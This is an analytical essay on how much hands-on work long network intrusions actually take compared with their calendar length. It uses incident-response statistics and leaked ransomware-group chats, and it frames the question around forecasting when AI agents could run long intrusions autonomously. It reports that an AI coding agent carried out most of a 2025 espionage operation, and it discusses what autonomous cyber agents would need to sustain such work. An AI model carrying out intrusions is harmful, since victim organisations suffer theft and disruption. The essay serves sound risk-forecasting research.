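# Active operator effort and elapsed time in months-long network intrusions

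## Long intrusions and the question of sustained coherence

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems, usually to steal data, extort money or disrupt the organisation's work. An intrusion campaign is everything the attackers do against one victim, from first access until they leave, reach their goal or can no longer get back in. Some campaigns finish within an hour, while others last for months. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives a median of 122 days between compromise and detection for espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026).

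The reported length of an intrusion counts calendar days, including nights, weekends and any weeks in which nobody touched the victim's network. The time spent working can be far shorter. This difference has started to matter to people who study AI risk, because they want to know when an AI system could run a long intrusion by itself, and the calendar length of human campaigns is the easiest number to use. By that measure, a two-month intrusion requires an AI with two months of coherence, meaning the ability to keep its goal, plan and knowledge consistent over a long task. That inference may be badly wrong if the human attackers worked for only a few days scattered across the two months.

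Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, suffered a campaign of about this length in 2021. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March, and on 14 May the attackers set off ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* gives both dates, which are 57 days apart. PwC, the consultancy that reviewed the attack for the HSE, wrote that the attacker "continued to operate in the environment over an eight-week period", as quoted by Porzio on the Irish news site JOE. Infosecurity Magazine's *HSE Missed Cyber-Attack's Warning Signs* restated this as criminals having "spent eight weeks accessing sensitive data".

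The dated events are more scattered than either phrase suggests. The Irish Times reports that the attackers took a step to secure lasting access on 25 March. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that they browsed folders and opened files on 12 and 13 May, just before the encryption. PwC's full timeline has other entries, and investigators can only date activity that left a trace, so the gaps don't prove the attackers were idle. The dates establish eight weeks of access, but more evidence is needed to show eight weeks of work.

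The same ambiguity appears in definitions of dangerous AI. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article presenting a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets a threshold for "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". Such agents could, at minimum, conduct operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Two teams can match that headcount and duration even if one works ten times as many hours as the other. Twenty people working full time for three months put in about 10,400 hours, while twenty people who each spend four hours a week on the victim put in about 1,040.

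### The course of a campaign

Defenders divide campaigns into stages by what the attacker is trying to achieve, and their schemes differ mainly in how many stages they use. MITRE, an American non-profit whose ATT&CK catalogue is the standard reference, lists fifteen such purposes. IBM's *Understanding the adversary* divides ransomware attacks into five stages, and *Lifecycle of a Ransomware Incident*, from New Zealand's government response team, CERT NZ, divides them into three.

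First access gives the attackers one machine or one account inside the victim's network. For the HSE it was a single workstation. The attackers gather information and set up their own computers beforehand, but they do this elsewhere, and the victim's records will rarely show it. They often gain first access before they have chosen a victim. According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, the vast majority of ransomware incidents start with criminals gathering access on a large scale and later filtering it for promising victims. The elapsed time of an intrusion can therefore begin before anyone has taken an interest in the organisation.

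Next the attackers want a foothold, which is reusable access that survives restarts. MITRE calls this persistence and counts changed passwords among the interruptions it has to withstand. A foothold makes waiting easier, because without one an attacker who stops work on Friday may have to break in again on Monday.

The attackers then explore the network to learn what sort of organisation they are in, which machines matter, where the valuable data sits and who administers the systems. This stage produces knowledge that somebody has to remember or write down.

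Attackers also need wider access, since the first machine is seldom the one they want. They collect account names and passwords, gain higher-level permissions and move to other parts of the network. This stage overlaps with exploration, because each new account lets them search more of the network, where they find more accounts. IBM puts reconnaissance, credential harvesting and movement between machines into one stage, presumably for this reason. The work depends heavily on what the attackers found earlier, so losing track of those findings would do more harm here than in any other part of a campaign.

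The final stage is theft or disruption. Ransomware crews commonly do both, copying data out and then destroying backups and encrypting files, which brings the campaign to a natural end. Espionage often has no such end, because a spy who can read an agency's mail this month will want to read it next month too. An espionage campaign may therefore continue long after the difficult part is over, simply because the access is still useful.

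The pace of intrusions varies widely even within one group. Microsoft tracked a criminal group it calls PARINACOTA, which usually went from entering a machine to demanding a ransom in less than an hour. At other times the group installed software to mine cryptocurrency or send spam, left, and returned to the same machines a few weeks later with ransomware. The elapsed times differ by a factor of several hundred. The hands-on time probably differs by much less, although Microsoft does not report it.

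### Operators, brokers and unattended software

Operators are the people who direct actions inside the victim's network by hand, which responders call hands-on-keyboard activity. Microsoft uses the phrase to distinguish such attacks from the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, in which malware spread between machines by itself.

The operator who finishes a campaign may not be the person who started it. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into networks, or buy stolen passwords in bulk, and sell the resulting access. According to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, a broker checks that the access works, estimates the size and value of the business, occasionally sets up a backup way in, and resells the package for thousands of dollars. Some brokers work to a customer's requirements, while others advertise to anyone, and the access goes unused until someone buys it. Passing access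 or unfinished work from one party to another is called a hand-off. It doesn't always involve a long pause. Kutscher puts the median time from first access to hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022.

Attackers can still divide the work after access to a network is sold. Under ransomware as a service, one group supplies the encrypting software and a customer, called an affiliate, obtains and uses the access. The group behind Conti, the ransomware in the HSE attack, mostly kept the work in-house and paid many of its operators a salary plus commission, but its members still had separate jobs. "The attacker" in an incident report can therefore be one person, colleagues working a shift, or several businesses whose members have never met.

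Malware can also run without an operator. An infected machine often contacts the attackers' control server on a regular schedule, which is called beaconing (ExtraHop, *What is C2 Beaconing?*). Malware may also lie dormant until instructions arrive, according to lecture notes from Rutgers. A machine can keep contacting the server for weeks while the attackers sleep, work on other victims or forget about it.

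Microsoft saw the effect in campaigns that used the Ryuk ransomware. Ryuk's operators entered networks through existing infections of the Trickbot malware, and the ransomware sometimes arrived weeks or months after the original infection. The Trickbot infections they activated varied widely in age, and Microsoft inferred that the operators probably kept some sort of list of infected machines and worked through it. The variation is hard to explain if a person had been working steadily on each victim since the day of infection.

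### Four ways to measure length

"How long did the intrusion take?" has at least four answers, and most of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

Elapsed time is the calendar time between two events in a campaign, whether or not anyone was working. Active operator time is the number of hours in which at least one attacker is directing actions by hand. Person-hours are the total labour of everyone involved, including work outside the victim's network such as writing tools, reading stolen documents and negotiating the ransom. Two operators working at the same time for an hour add one hour of active operator time and two person-hours.

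The number of decisions in a campaign is the number of points at which someone must choose between courses of action in light of what the campaign has found so far. It can be unrelated to the number of hours worked. An operator may spend an afternoon copying files without making any significant choice, or take a minute to approve an action that commits the campaign to a week of work. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the operation in a 2025 espionage campaign, while humans selected targets, reviewed its findings and approved further actions.

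Decisions are also the hardest of the four to count, because logs don't record them as such. The closest measure in AI testing is the number of steps in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Steps are only a rough substitute for decisions, because some follow mechanically from the step before.

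Dividing two of these quantities gives a simple summary of how busy a campaign was:

$$\text{active share} = \frac{\text{active operator time}}{\text{elapsed time}}$$

In a hypothetical 60-day campaign, the operators work in ten sessions of four hours each. A session is a stretch of activity with a gap longer than a stated threshold before and after it. Active operator time is 10 × 4 = 40 hours, and elapsed time is 60 × 24 = 1,440 hours, so the active share is 40 / 1,440, or about 3%.

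That number is less dramatic than it sounds, because even a 40-hour job takes up only 24% of the 168 hours in a week. The invented operators worked roughly an eighth of full-time hours. An active share also means little without the underlying hours, because it can change for reasons unrelated to effort. If a broker had held the access for 30 days before the first session, elapsed time would rise to 2,160 hours and the active share would drop below 2%, even though the operators had worked the same number of hours.

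The 40 hours also leave out some of the labour. Suppose two operators attended every session and a colleague spent another 60 hours reading the stolen documents. The campaign would then have taken 140 person-hours. If its outcome also depended on 30 real decisions, its length could correctly be given as 1,440 elapsed hours, 40 session hours, 140 person-hours or 30 decisions.

### Two claims about coherence

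One claim is that calendar length overstates the coherence an attacker needs, because waiting takes no thought and software maintains access in the meantime. Relying on calendar length could cause a large error in AI forecasting. A common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Someone who reads the invented campaign as two months of full-time work would look for a time horizon of about 340 hours, but the operators worked for only 40. The difference is more than eightfold, or about three doublings, and forecasters usually track time horizons by how often they double. Even 40 hours might be too high if ten four-hour tasks with good notes between them are easier than one unbroken 40-hour task.

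The trade in access lends this some support. A broker sells access to a stranger, who continues from a short description, and the campaign survives a complete change of personnel. But brokers usually sell an early foothold, before anyone has learned much about the network. Taking over from an operator halfway through exploring it would be a much harder test, and the market for initial access is little evidence of how well that goes.

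The opposing claim is that active hours understate the coherence needed, because plans, knowledge and restraint must last through the gaps between sessions. An operator who logs in on day 40 of the invented campaign has to notice if the plan from day 12 no longer makes sense. The operator also needs to know which accounts work, which machines the defenders watch and what the group has already taken. Some of that knowledge will be out of date, because passwords change and administrators replace equipment. The operator may also need to leave an inviting server alone because somebody worked out three weeks earlier that touching it would give the campaign away.

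People stay coherent over a long intrusion by using memory, notes and colleagues, and this rarely shows up as hours worked. An AI agent has to keep the material in the text it is currently working from, or store it and retrieve the right part later. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes agents that perform worse on long tasks than on short ones and manage memory poorly over them, ending up with erroneous or redundant material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, likewise lists losing track of the state of an operation among the failures that kept AI from carrying out long attacks reliably. Models have improved a good deal since, so neither work is much of a guide to what AI can do now, but both are useful for showing that the difficulty lies in what the agent carries forward.

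Restraint may demand more of an agent than of a human operator, who leaves the victim's network alone just by going to bed. An agent that runs around the clock would have to keep choosing not to act for weeks, unless whoever deployed it used a timer to switch it off between sessions.

Both claims could be true of the same campaign. If so, it requires more coherence than 40 hours of work but less than two months of full-time work. How much more depends on how much information operators must carry from one session to the next, and how much harm losing some of it does. If a newcomer could pick up each session from a page of notes, that would suggest that calendar length overstates the problem. Signs that active hours understate it would include operators repeating old work, making mistakes after a break or spending the first hour of each session finding their place.

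## What dwell-time statistics measure

Most public figures on the length of intrusions come from companies that investigate break-ins for clients. These companies usually report dwell time, the elapsed time from first compromise to detection, because clients want to know how quickly they would notice an attacker. The figures were not designed to show how long attackers worked, and they are much more useful for setting limits on that time than for measuring it.

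### Dating the start and the end

Investigators usually arrive after an intrusion is under way, so they search whatever records survive for the earliest sign of the attacker, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer. They treat the date of that sign as the start of the intrusion, though the attacker may have arrived well before then.

The end date depends on who notices the intrusion. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time. Outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the other 14%, typically with a ransom note. A ransom note can arrive long after the attackers have finished their work inside the network. Attackers using the CL0P extortion brand broke into companies' Oracle business software in August 2025 and emailed their demands in September. A victim that first learned of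 the theft from the email would have a dwell time of several weeks, even if the attackers had copied everything in an afternoon.

Dwell time partly measures how alert the victim is. According to Kutscher, a vice-president at Mandiant, the 2025 median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. The second figure was 11 days a year earlier, and it's hard to believe that the work attackers needed to do in those cases also more than doubled. Mandiant's overall median fell from 416 days in 2011, when victims found only 6% of intrusions themselves, to 10 days in 2023. Better detection and the growth of ransomware, which is hard for victims to miss, probably explain much of that fall.

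Dwell time is a poor measure of labour. In the 2025 data, the median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. An IT worker employed full-time for 122 days would work about 700 hours, perhaps nearly all of them on the employer's ordinary business. A spy who logged in for two hours a week over the same period would work about 35 hours.

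### Why the medians differ

Mandiant's median dwell time across all cases was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. *Nowhere, man* (2026), by the British security company Sophos, reports a median of three days for 661 cases handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The almost fivefold difference between the two companies' medians probably does not reflect an equally large difference in how fast the attackers worked.

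Monitoring is one reason for the gap. About 69% of the Sophos cases came from clients whose networks the company was already monitoring, and their median dwell time was two days. The rest came from its incident-response teams, which clients typically call once they suspect trouble, and their median was five days. The two sets of clients may differ in other ways, but monitoring should shorten dwell times even if the attackers behave identically.

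Sophos and Mandiant also have different clients. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of Sophos's cases, and an attacker has less to explore in a small network. Mandiant's figures cover what it calls targeted attacks, most often on technology and financial companies. They include long espionage and IT-worker cases, to which Kutscher largely attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days. A larger share of long cases can raise the median even if no individual attacker slows down.

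A company's pricing can also affect which incidents it investigates. Sophos saw four times as many attempts to take over business email accounts as in the previous year, and suspects the reason is that it had started selling investigations by the hour, so clients could afford to have small incidents investigated. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, a review of several such reports for the training organisation SANS, warns that each company's statistics reflect its own clients and may not match what any other organisation experiences.

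Sophos also times some events within the intrusion, and these times are more useful than the total for estimating work. The median attacker took 3.4 hours to first target the directory server, the machine that holds the accounts and permissions for a Windows network. Data theft, where it occurred, came about 79 hours after the start and 1.9 hours before detection. These figures cover different subsets of cases, so subtracting one from another is somewhat unreliable, but they suggest that around three days often pass between the first attempt on the directory server and the theft.

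Sophos thinks attackers are now probably moving as fast as they can and seldom just look around, but its timings are also consistent with attackers spending much of an intrusion away from the network. An attacker who goes after the main server within hours and starts copying files three days later may have spent those days working through a difficult network, or may have spent most of them asleep or busy with another victim.

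### Time to ransom and the count of actions

Time to ransom runs from first access to the launch of ransomware, so the attackers determine when it ends. It is therefore a better guide to their pace than dwell time, although it leaves out every attack that defenders stopped before the launch.

Huntress, an American company that protects many smaller organisations, publishes the most detailed recent figures. Its *For Ransomware, Time (to Ransom) is Money* gives an average time to ransom of almost 17 hours, based on cases going back to late 2023. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reports that several groups, including Play and Akira, averaged about six hours. Huntress (2026) put the average for 2025 at 20 hours in its February update.

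The explanations for the increase have different implications for labour. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) suggests that attackers spent more time finding and copying data, used slower and stealthier methods, and waited longer for brokers to hand over access. Searching for data is work, but waiting for a broker isn't. The three extra hours could consist of either. (Mandiant's 22-second median for hand-offs doesn't settle the matter, because it measures when the second group can get in and not when it starts work.)

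These averages are far below Mandiant's nine-day median for ransomware, partly because Mandiant includes intrusions that victims discovered before any encryption. When the attackers announced themselves, Mandiant's median was five days, six times Huntress's average. The gap between the two medians is probably wider, since a few slow cases can pull an average well above the median. Huntress cautions that attackers move around small networks differently from large ones.

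| Source | Cases | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | All, 2025 | Median dwell time | 14 days |
| Kutscher | Espionage, 2025 | Median dwell time | 122 days |
| Kutscher | Ransomware, 2025 | Median dwell time | 9 days |
| Sophos | All, 2024–25 | Median dwell time | 3 days |
| Huntress | Ransomware, 2025 | Average time to ransom | 20 hours |

Ransomware crews had already become much faster by 2023. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware dwell times now measured in hours, says Secureworks* reports that the median dwell time in cases handled by the security company Secureworks fell within a year from four and a half days to under 24 hours. In a tenth of cases, the attackers launched ransomware within five hours. Don Smith, who led threat intelligence at Secureworks, thought criminals were hurrying to avoid detection and had switched to simpler attacks instead of encrypting large organisations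 across many sites. If so, the work per victim probably fell too. The trend doesn't seem to have continued, since Huntress's average has risen and the share of Mandiant's ransomware cases discovered within a week fell from 56.5% in 2024 to 48.1% in 2025.

Huntress also counted attackers' actions in the 48 hours before they launched ransomware, and found an average of 18. Huntress's *Breaking Down Ransomware Attacks and How to Stay Ahead* lists the main kinds as gaining higher permissions, moving to other machines, running scripts, downloading tools and uploading files. Data theft was the most common. Attackers using Phobos or Maze ransomware averaged more than 30 actions, while those using Conti, Play or Black Basta averaged fewer than ten. Huntress's 2026 ransomware figures don't include a new count.

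The number of actions an attacker takes is a better measure of effort than duration is, because ignoring the network for a week adds 168 hours to the duration but no actions. Actions still vary widely in how much work they take. Starting a script may take seconds, while finding the files worth stealing may take an evening.

The number of actions in an intrusion isn't enough to determine how long an operator worked. As a hypothetical example, if each of the 18 actions took ten minutes of an operator's time, including reading the results, the attack would need three hours of work, or about 18% of a 17-hour intrusion. At 30 minutes each, it would need nine hours, or about 53%.

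The count is also incomplete because Huntress sometimes arrived after an attack had begun, or had its software on only some of the victim's machines. Chapman cites a three-hour attack, documented by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the intruders touched only one monitored machine. The 48-hour window should matter little in a typical Huntress case, which ends sooner, but it cuts off the early work in longer ones.

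### Missing evidence and missing cases

The most obvious gap in the evidence is missing old logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. An investigator with only those logs would see less than a quarter of such an intrusion and might date its start about ten months too late. Some intruders also destroy logs or disguise changes to files.

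Sophos found that some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for just 24 hours. Short logs distort the recorded length of long intrusions much more than they distort the median. If investigators recorded every intrusion longer than a week as lasting seven days, Sophos's median would still be three days, because those cases would remain in the upper half. But the data would no longer show any months-long intrusions. Sophos also excluded cases it couldn't clarify enough, which may have removed some of the intrusions with the worst records.

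Start dates are uncertain even for quick attacks. Huntress found suspicious account activity at least seven days before the ransomware in about 17% of incidents, and thinks brokers were checking that stolen passwords worked. Its 20-hour average can't include all of that time if both figures describe the same incidents. Seven days is 168 hours, so those 17% would bring the average to at least 28 hours even if every other attack took no time. Huntress must often be counting from a later event, which is reasonable for measuring the final attack but leaves out the wait before it.

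Dwell-time statistics exclude intrusions that nobody detects. This probably affects espionage most, since spies, unlike extortionists, have no reason to reveal themselves. Sophos's investigators also often see data thieves leave without identifying themselves. The undetected intrusions could be longer than the known ones, because nobody interrupted them, or shorter, because the attackers left before anyone looked.

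Ransomware attackers, by contrast, often end the dwell time themselves by announcing the attack. They did so in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, compared with 10% of other cases. The median dwell time for ransomware was 12 days when victims discovered the attackers themselves, but five days when the attackers announced themselves. This may be because slower attackers give defenders more time to find them, while faster ones finish first. Discovery also cut the slower attacks short, so the 12-day median is lower than it would have been if those attackers had been left alone.

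Finally, a median gives little information about the longest cases. The median in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, but about 38% lasted more than 30 days and about 6% lasted more than a year. These long cases matter most for the question of sustained coherence.

### The limits these figures set

Active operator time can't exceed elapsed time, so a reliable duration sets an upper limit on it. If the ransomware attacks in Huntress's data lasted 20 hours on average, their operators were active for at most 20 hours on average, or half of an ordinary working week. Work done before the first recorded sign of an attack would raise that limit somewhat, and person-hours could exceed it if several people worked at once.

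For espionage, the upper limit that dwell time sets on hours of activity is too high to be much use. A dwell time of 122 days allows up to 2,928 hours of activity, which would fit either a team working around the clock or one person logging in every two weeks. Dwell time is least informative about labour in the longest campaigns, where the elapsed time makes the task look hardest.

The figures show that ransomware campaigns usually don't last for months. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and about 22% of those cases lasted more than 30 days, compared with about 41% of all other cases. Ransomware therefore accounted for roughly one in thirteen of the intrusions that lasted more than a month, and about one in twenty-five of those that lasted more than six months. None of the ransomware cases lasted more than a year.

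Espionage is the most likely explanation for much of the rest, since half of the espionage cases lasted about four months or more. Kutscher doesn't give espionage's exact share, and North Korean IT workers also account for some of the long cases. Eight-week ransomware campaigns like the one against Ireland's health service still happen, but espionage is now the first explanation to consider for an intrusion that lasted half a year.

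## What leaked ransomware records show about the work

Since 2021, insiders and hackers have published the instructions, chats and case records of several ransomware groups. These files cover planning, hand-offs and negotiations that don't appear in a victim's logs. They record who did which job and, for a few victims, when a case moved from one stage to the next. They don't record hours worked, so estimating those still takes some guesswork.

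### The leaks and their reliability

The earliest of these leaks was a set of manuals from Conti, the group behind the attack on Ireland's health service. According to *Analysis of leaked Conti’s internal data* (2022), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, someone called m1Geelka posted them on a criminal forum in August 2021, apparently because Conti was slow to pay. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, translated them into English. m1Geelka later claimed to have held back the more private material, so the manuals may be incomplete. They are probably genuine, since KELA reports that Conti's own chats contained 16 procedures, at least some of which overlapped with the manuals.

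Those chats came out in February and March 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The leaker, whom KELA describes as a suspected Ukrainian researcher, published messages from two chat systems, Jabber and Rocket.Chat. The Jabber logs have a gap of more than two months around the end of 2020. By then, Conti's members were moving most of their discussion of particular hacks to Rocket.Chat. Check Point Research, in *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022), also found that some messages were missing and others encrypted.

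Former Conti members later ran Black Basta, whose chats were leaked on Telegram in February 2025. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025) counts 196,045 messages. The leaker accused the group of attacking Russian banks, though Flare considers the real motive unknown. KELA's *Inside the Black Basta Leak* (2025) matched login details in the chats to ones in its own collection of stolen passwords, which is a better check on the chats' authenticity than the leaker's word.

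In May 2025, hackers released the database behind the website where LockBit's affiliates build their ransomware and bargain with victims. Gray, Manatova and colleagues checked it against outside evidence in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*. They traced 18 ransom payments on the public Bitcoin ledger and found matching records for 29 of the 39 organisations that LockBit named publicly in the same period. About an eighth of the expected victim records are missing.

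Records from two more groups leaked in 2026. In May someone released chats from The Gentlemen, one of the year's most active ransomware groups. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) reports that the group confirmed the breach and called the leak very partial. The chats cover only 66 of more than 400 claimed victims, and the channel for choosing targets is missing. In October an unidentified source posted the files of the Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, which extorts companies over stolen data. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis tied payment addresses in the files to known extortions but could not verify everything else in them.

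| Group | Published | Period covered | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | August 2021 | – | Manuals for operators |
| Conti | February–March 2022 | June 2020 to February 2022, with gaps | Staff chats |
| Black Basta | February 2025 | September 2023 to September 2024 | Staff chats |
| LockBit | May 2025 | December 2024 to April 2025 | Victim records and negotiations |
| The Gentlemen | May 2026 | November 2025 to April 2026 | Chats from 22 rooms |
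| Silent Ransom Group | October 2026 | August 2025 to September 2026 | Staff chats and victim lists |

### The Conti playbook as a work plan

The parts of the playbook that Talos describes begin once an operator is inside the victim's network. The operator explores it, looks for administrators' accounts, collects passwords and uses them to reach more of the network. The 16 procedures in Conti's chats run from reconnaissance to copying out data. Other teams set the ransom and negotiated with the victim, so an operator who followed the whole playbook would complete only part of a campaign.

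Much of the work is routine. Setting up standard tools and listing a network's users takes more patience than insight, and Talos found the playbook's instructions meticulous and easy to follow. Hunting for administrators seems to need more judgement. The playbook gives several ways to do it, including looking up employees' jobs on social media, but the operator has to decide which accounts are worth pursuing. The playbook also reflects knowledge of where companies tend to keep their most valuable data, though the operator still has to recognise it.

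Talos concluded that people with relatively little experience could use the playbook to break into a major company's network. It based this conclusion on reading the instructions, not on watching beginners try them. m1Geelka, who claimed an interest in IT but no professional skill at breaking into systems, may be a good example of the intended reader. The playbook refers to team leads, chats and conferences, so a beginner who got stuck probably had somebody to ask. More experienced criminals ask for help too. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that qbit, an operator who worked on many of that group's cases, frequently requested manuals and guidance.

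Talos gives no durations for the stages, and they would be hard to infer from a list of steps. Exploring a network of 12,000 machines takes longer than exploring one of 50, even if the instructions are identical. A written procedure also leaves out failures and delays, such as passwords that don't work or an afternoon spent waiting for a team lead to reply. On the other hand, operators following the playbook do at least one common task by hand that Talos's investigators usually see attackers do with a script, and Talos describes the manual way as much more time-consuming. An estimate of hours based on the playbook could therefore be too low or too high.

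The playbook is better evidence about memory. An operator who has the general method in writing doesn't need to remember it between sessions, only how far the work on this victim has got and what they have learned about the network. Luna Moth has similar guidance for phone calls. *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) describes scripts for members who call victims while posing as IT support, with advice on handling people who become suspicious.

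### Shifts, weekends and time zones

Krebs on Security (2022), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Conti gave each employee a five-day week. It staggered their schedules so that someone was always available to fix problems with its network of infected machines or to answer victims. Covering one job for all 168 hours in a week takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. A victim could therefore face a group that never seemed to sleep, although its members did. (Not always, since some employees complained about working for days without a break.)

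The security company ReliaQuest, in *Five things we learned from the Conti chat logs*, found that Conti members sent about one fifth as many messages at weekends as on weekdays, and concluded that Conti doesn't work weekends. Activity peaked between 12:00 and 18:00 in an unknown time zone. But the 60,694 messages ReliaQuest counted came from Jabber and date from January 2021 onwards, by which time members had moved most of their discussion of particular hacks to Rocket.Chat. The weekend drop may therefore mostly reflect the working hours of programmers, testers and managers.

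Check Point Research found that the Conti members who broke into networks were constantly on call. A free weekend was a cause for celebration, and managers expected them to be available even at New Year. Check Point attributes this to the risk that an operator's absence could give defenders time to catch an intrusion that would otherwise have succeeded. Being on call isn't the same as working, but it suggests that Conti's managers didn't think it was safe to leave an active intrusion unattended for two days.

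The Gentlemen stayed active through the weekend. Ransom-ISAC counted 668 messages on Sundays, the busiest day, and 372 on Fridays, the quietest. Most activity fell between 10:00 and 21:00 UTC, but one member, quant, kept almost opposite hours, from about midnight to 11:00. Ransom-ISAC thinks quant probably lived in Asia. Part of quant's work was checking stolen logins, which colleagues could use later without being online at the same time. A burst of messages around midnight UTC, mostly from quant and the group's leader, zeta88, may come from the hour or two when one was finishing for the day and the other was starting.

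### Several victims at once

Operators could leave one case untouched because they were busy with another. KELA's *Black Basta Leak* (2025) reports that members shared business-directory profiles of at least 368 companies in about a year, roughly one a day. About 42 of those companies later became confirmed victims. According to Check Point Research, the Gentlemen's leader assigned targets to groups of two or three people, and members who worked on an intrusion together split the profits. Martin describes about 50 organisations in the Silent Ransom Group's records. Members tracked them as a sales team would, through stages called "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold".

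Gray and colleagues used LockBit's database to measure the time between an affiliate making a copy of the ransomware for a particular target and the victim's record appearing. The median was 3.7 days, the mean was 11.8 days and the longest was 98.8 days. The shortest was 1.7 seconds, presumably a test. The first chat message typically followed the record within seconds, so the record probably appeared when somebody opened the link in the ransom note. The wait could therefore include time when the affiliate was finishing the intrusion or working on something else, or when the victim hadn't opened the link yet.

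The negotiations didn't involve much writing either. Cisco Talos' *xoxo to Prague* counts 4,423 messages in LockBit's chats with 208 victims, or about 21 per victim, including those the victims sent. Replies could also be slow. According to Krebs on Security, a manager at Conti complained that the group sometimes left victims without an answer for half a day. Victims might have mistaken such delays for a deliberate tactic.

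### From access to extortion

Two Black Basta cases have enough dates to separate the intrusion from the waiting before and after it. In the first, a broker offered access to ZircoDATA, an Australian company, on a criminal forum on 24 January 2024 and sold it the same day. Black Basta's members first discussed the company on 5 February and shared more passwords within two hours. Six hours later one of them wrote "DONE", which KELA takes to mean they had got into the network. On 8 February they discussed preparing a public threat, and KELA thinks they had finished stealing data and deploying ransomware by then. They named ZircoDATA on their website on 22 February.

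Based on the chats, the work inside the network took place on about four of the 15 calendar days between the sale and the discussion of extortion. If one operator was active for 12 hours on each of those four days, active operator time would be 48 of 360 hours, or about 13%. The 12 hours are a guess, and operators working in shifts could have doubled them. KELA also only infers that Black Basta was the buyer. If it wasn't, the 12 days before the first message may have nothing to do with how the group works.

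The second victim, a Brazilian manufacturer, seems to have taken less work. According to KELA, members shared a login on 16 October 2023, and the group's own records date the ransomware infection to 18 October. On 7 November they prepared to publish the stolen data, and three days later they named the company. The login had been circulating in a collection of stolen passwords since 10 March, 220 days before it appeared in the chats. That period shouldn't count as part of the intrusion, because there is no sign that the group used the login then. Including it could make this look like an eight-month attack, even though the operators were in the network for about two days.

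These short stays agree with Kroll's *Black Basta*, an analysis from before the leak that gives a typical stay of two to three days. Kroll sometimes found a long dormant period after the first infection, and suggests that somebody may have been selling the access.

Both cases may still have been unusually quick. KELA reports an average of about 75 days between members first discussing a company's directory profile and publicly naming the company. ZircoDATA took 17 days and the Brazilian manufacturer about 25. A few very slow cases could account for much of the difference, but some must have taken far longer than these two. The average also doesn't measure how much of that time members spent working.

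One slow case was the attack on Ascension, a large American hospital operator. In *BlackBasta Leaks*, the security blogger BushidoToken (2025) found Black Basta members sharing 14 employees' email addresses on 3 November 2023, 187 days before they launched the ransomware on 8 May 2024. BushidoToken compares the campaign to a state-sponsored intrusion, with months of planning and numerous attempts to get in.

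The two dates are weak evidence for that conclusion, because BushidoToken cites no dated activity between them and the earlier one marks the group's first known interest in Ascension, not its first access. eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks* reports that someone offered the operator, gg, access to an associated Catholic healthcare facility that November, so the attackers may have had a way in early on. But after the attack, another member learned that Ascension was a group of hospitals and immediately recommended unlocking its files for free. That person may have had no part in the intrusion, but the reaction suggests that the whole group had not been studying Ascension for six months.

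### Passing a case on

The Ascension chats also contain an unusually clear hand-off. gg ran the intrusion, and a colleague called tinker volunteered to negotiate. gg gave tinker a summary covering the size of the network, its security products, the date of the attack, the amount of stolen data and the folder that held it. tinker then tried to estimate Ascension's daily financial losses, asked to see the stolen files and proposed a strategy. A short summary was enough because tinker was starting a different job. It would have been much less useful to someone taking over the exploration of the network, who would need to know which of its more than 12,000 servers gg had already searched.

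Conti built its business around such hand-offs. Its hacking teams broke in, stole data and deployed the ransomware. Researchers then studied the company and its files, and negotiators took over. KELA follows one victim, a supplier of heating equipment, through the later stages. Two members settled on a demand of $800,000 on 12 December 2021, and eight days later the company agreed to pay $500,000. When the company had trouble unlocking its files in January, a third member dealt with the problem.

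Operators lost some information when they passed work to one another. When a Canadian electrical contractor asked for certain files, a negotiator called bio couldn't find them and complained that the hacking team had never downloaded everything on the list that Conti showed the victim. Passing work on could also cause delays. LockBit's affiliates couldn't unlock files themselves, so a victim who wanted proof that decryption worked often had to wait several hours, or until the next day, for the administrator.

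None of these examples involves a new operator taking over a half-explored network. In one deal, an outside supplier asked Conti for 35% of the ransom for access with full administrator rights, or 15% for access as an ordinary user. Conti agreed to take only the ordinary access, so its own operators did the exploration from near the beginning. The lower price was probably the main reason, but the deal doesn't suggest that Conti put much value on taking over someone else's progress.

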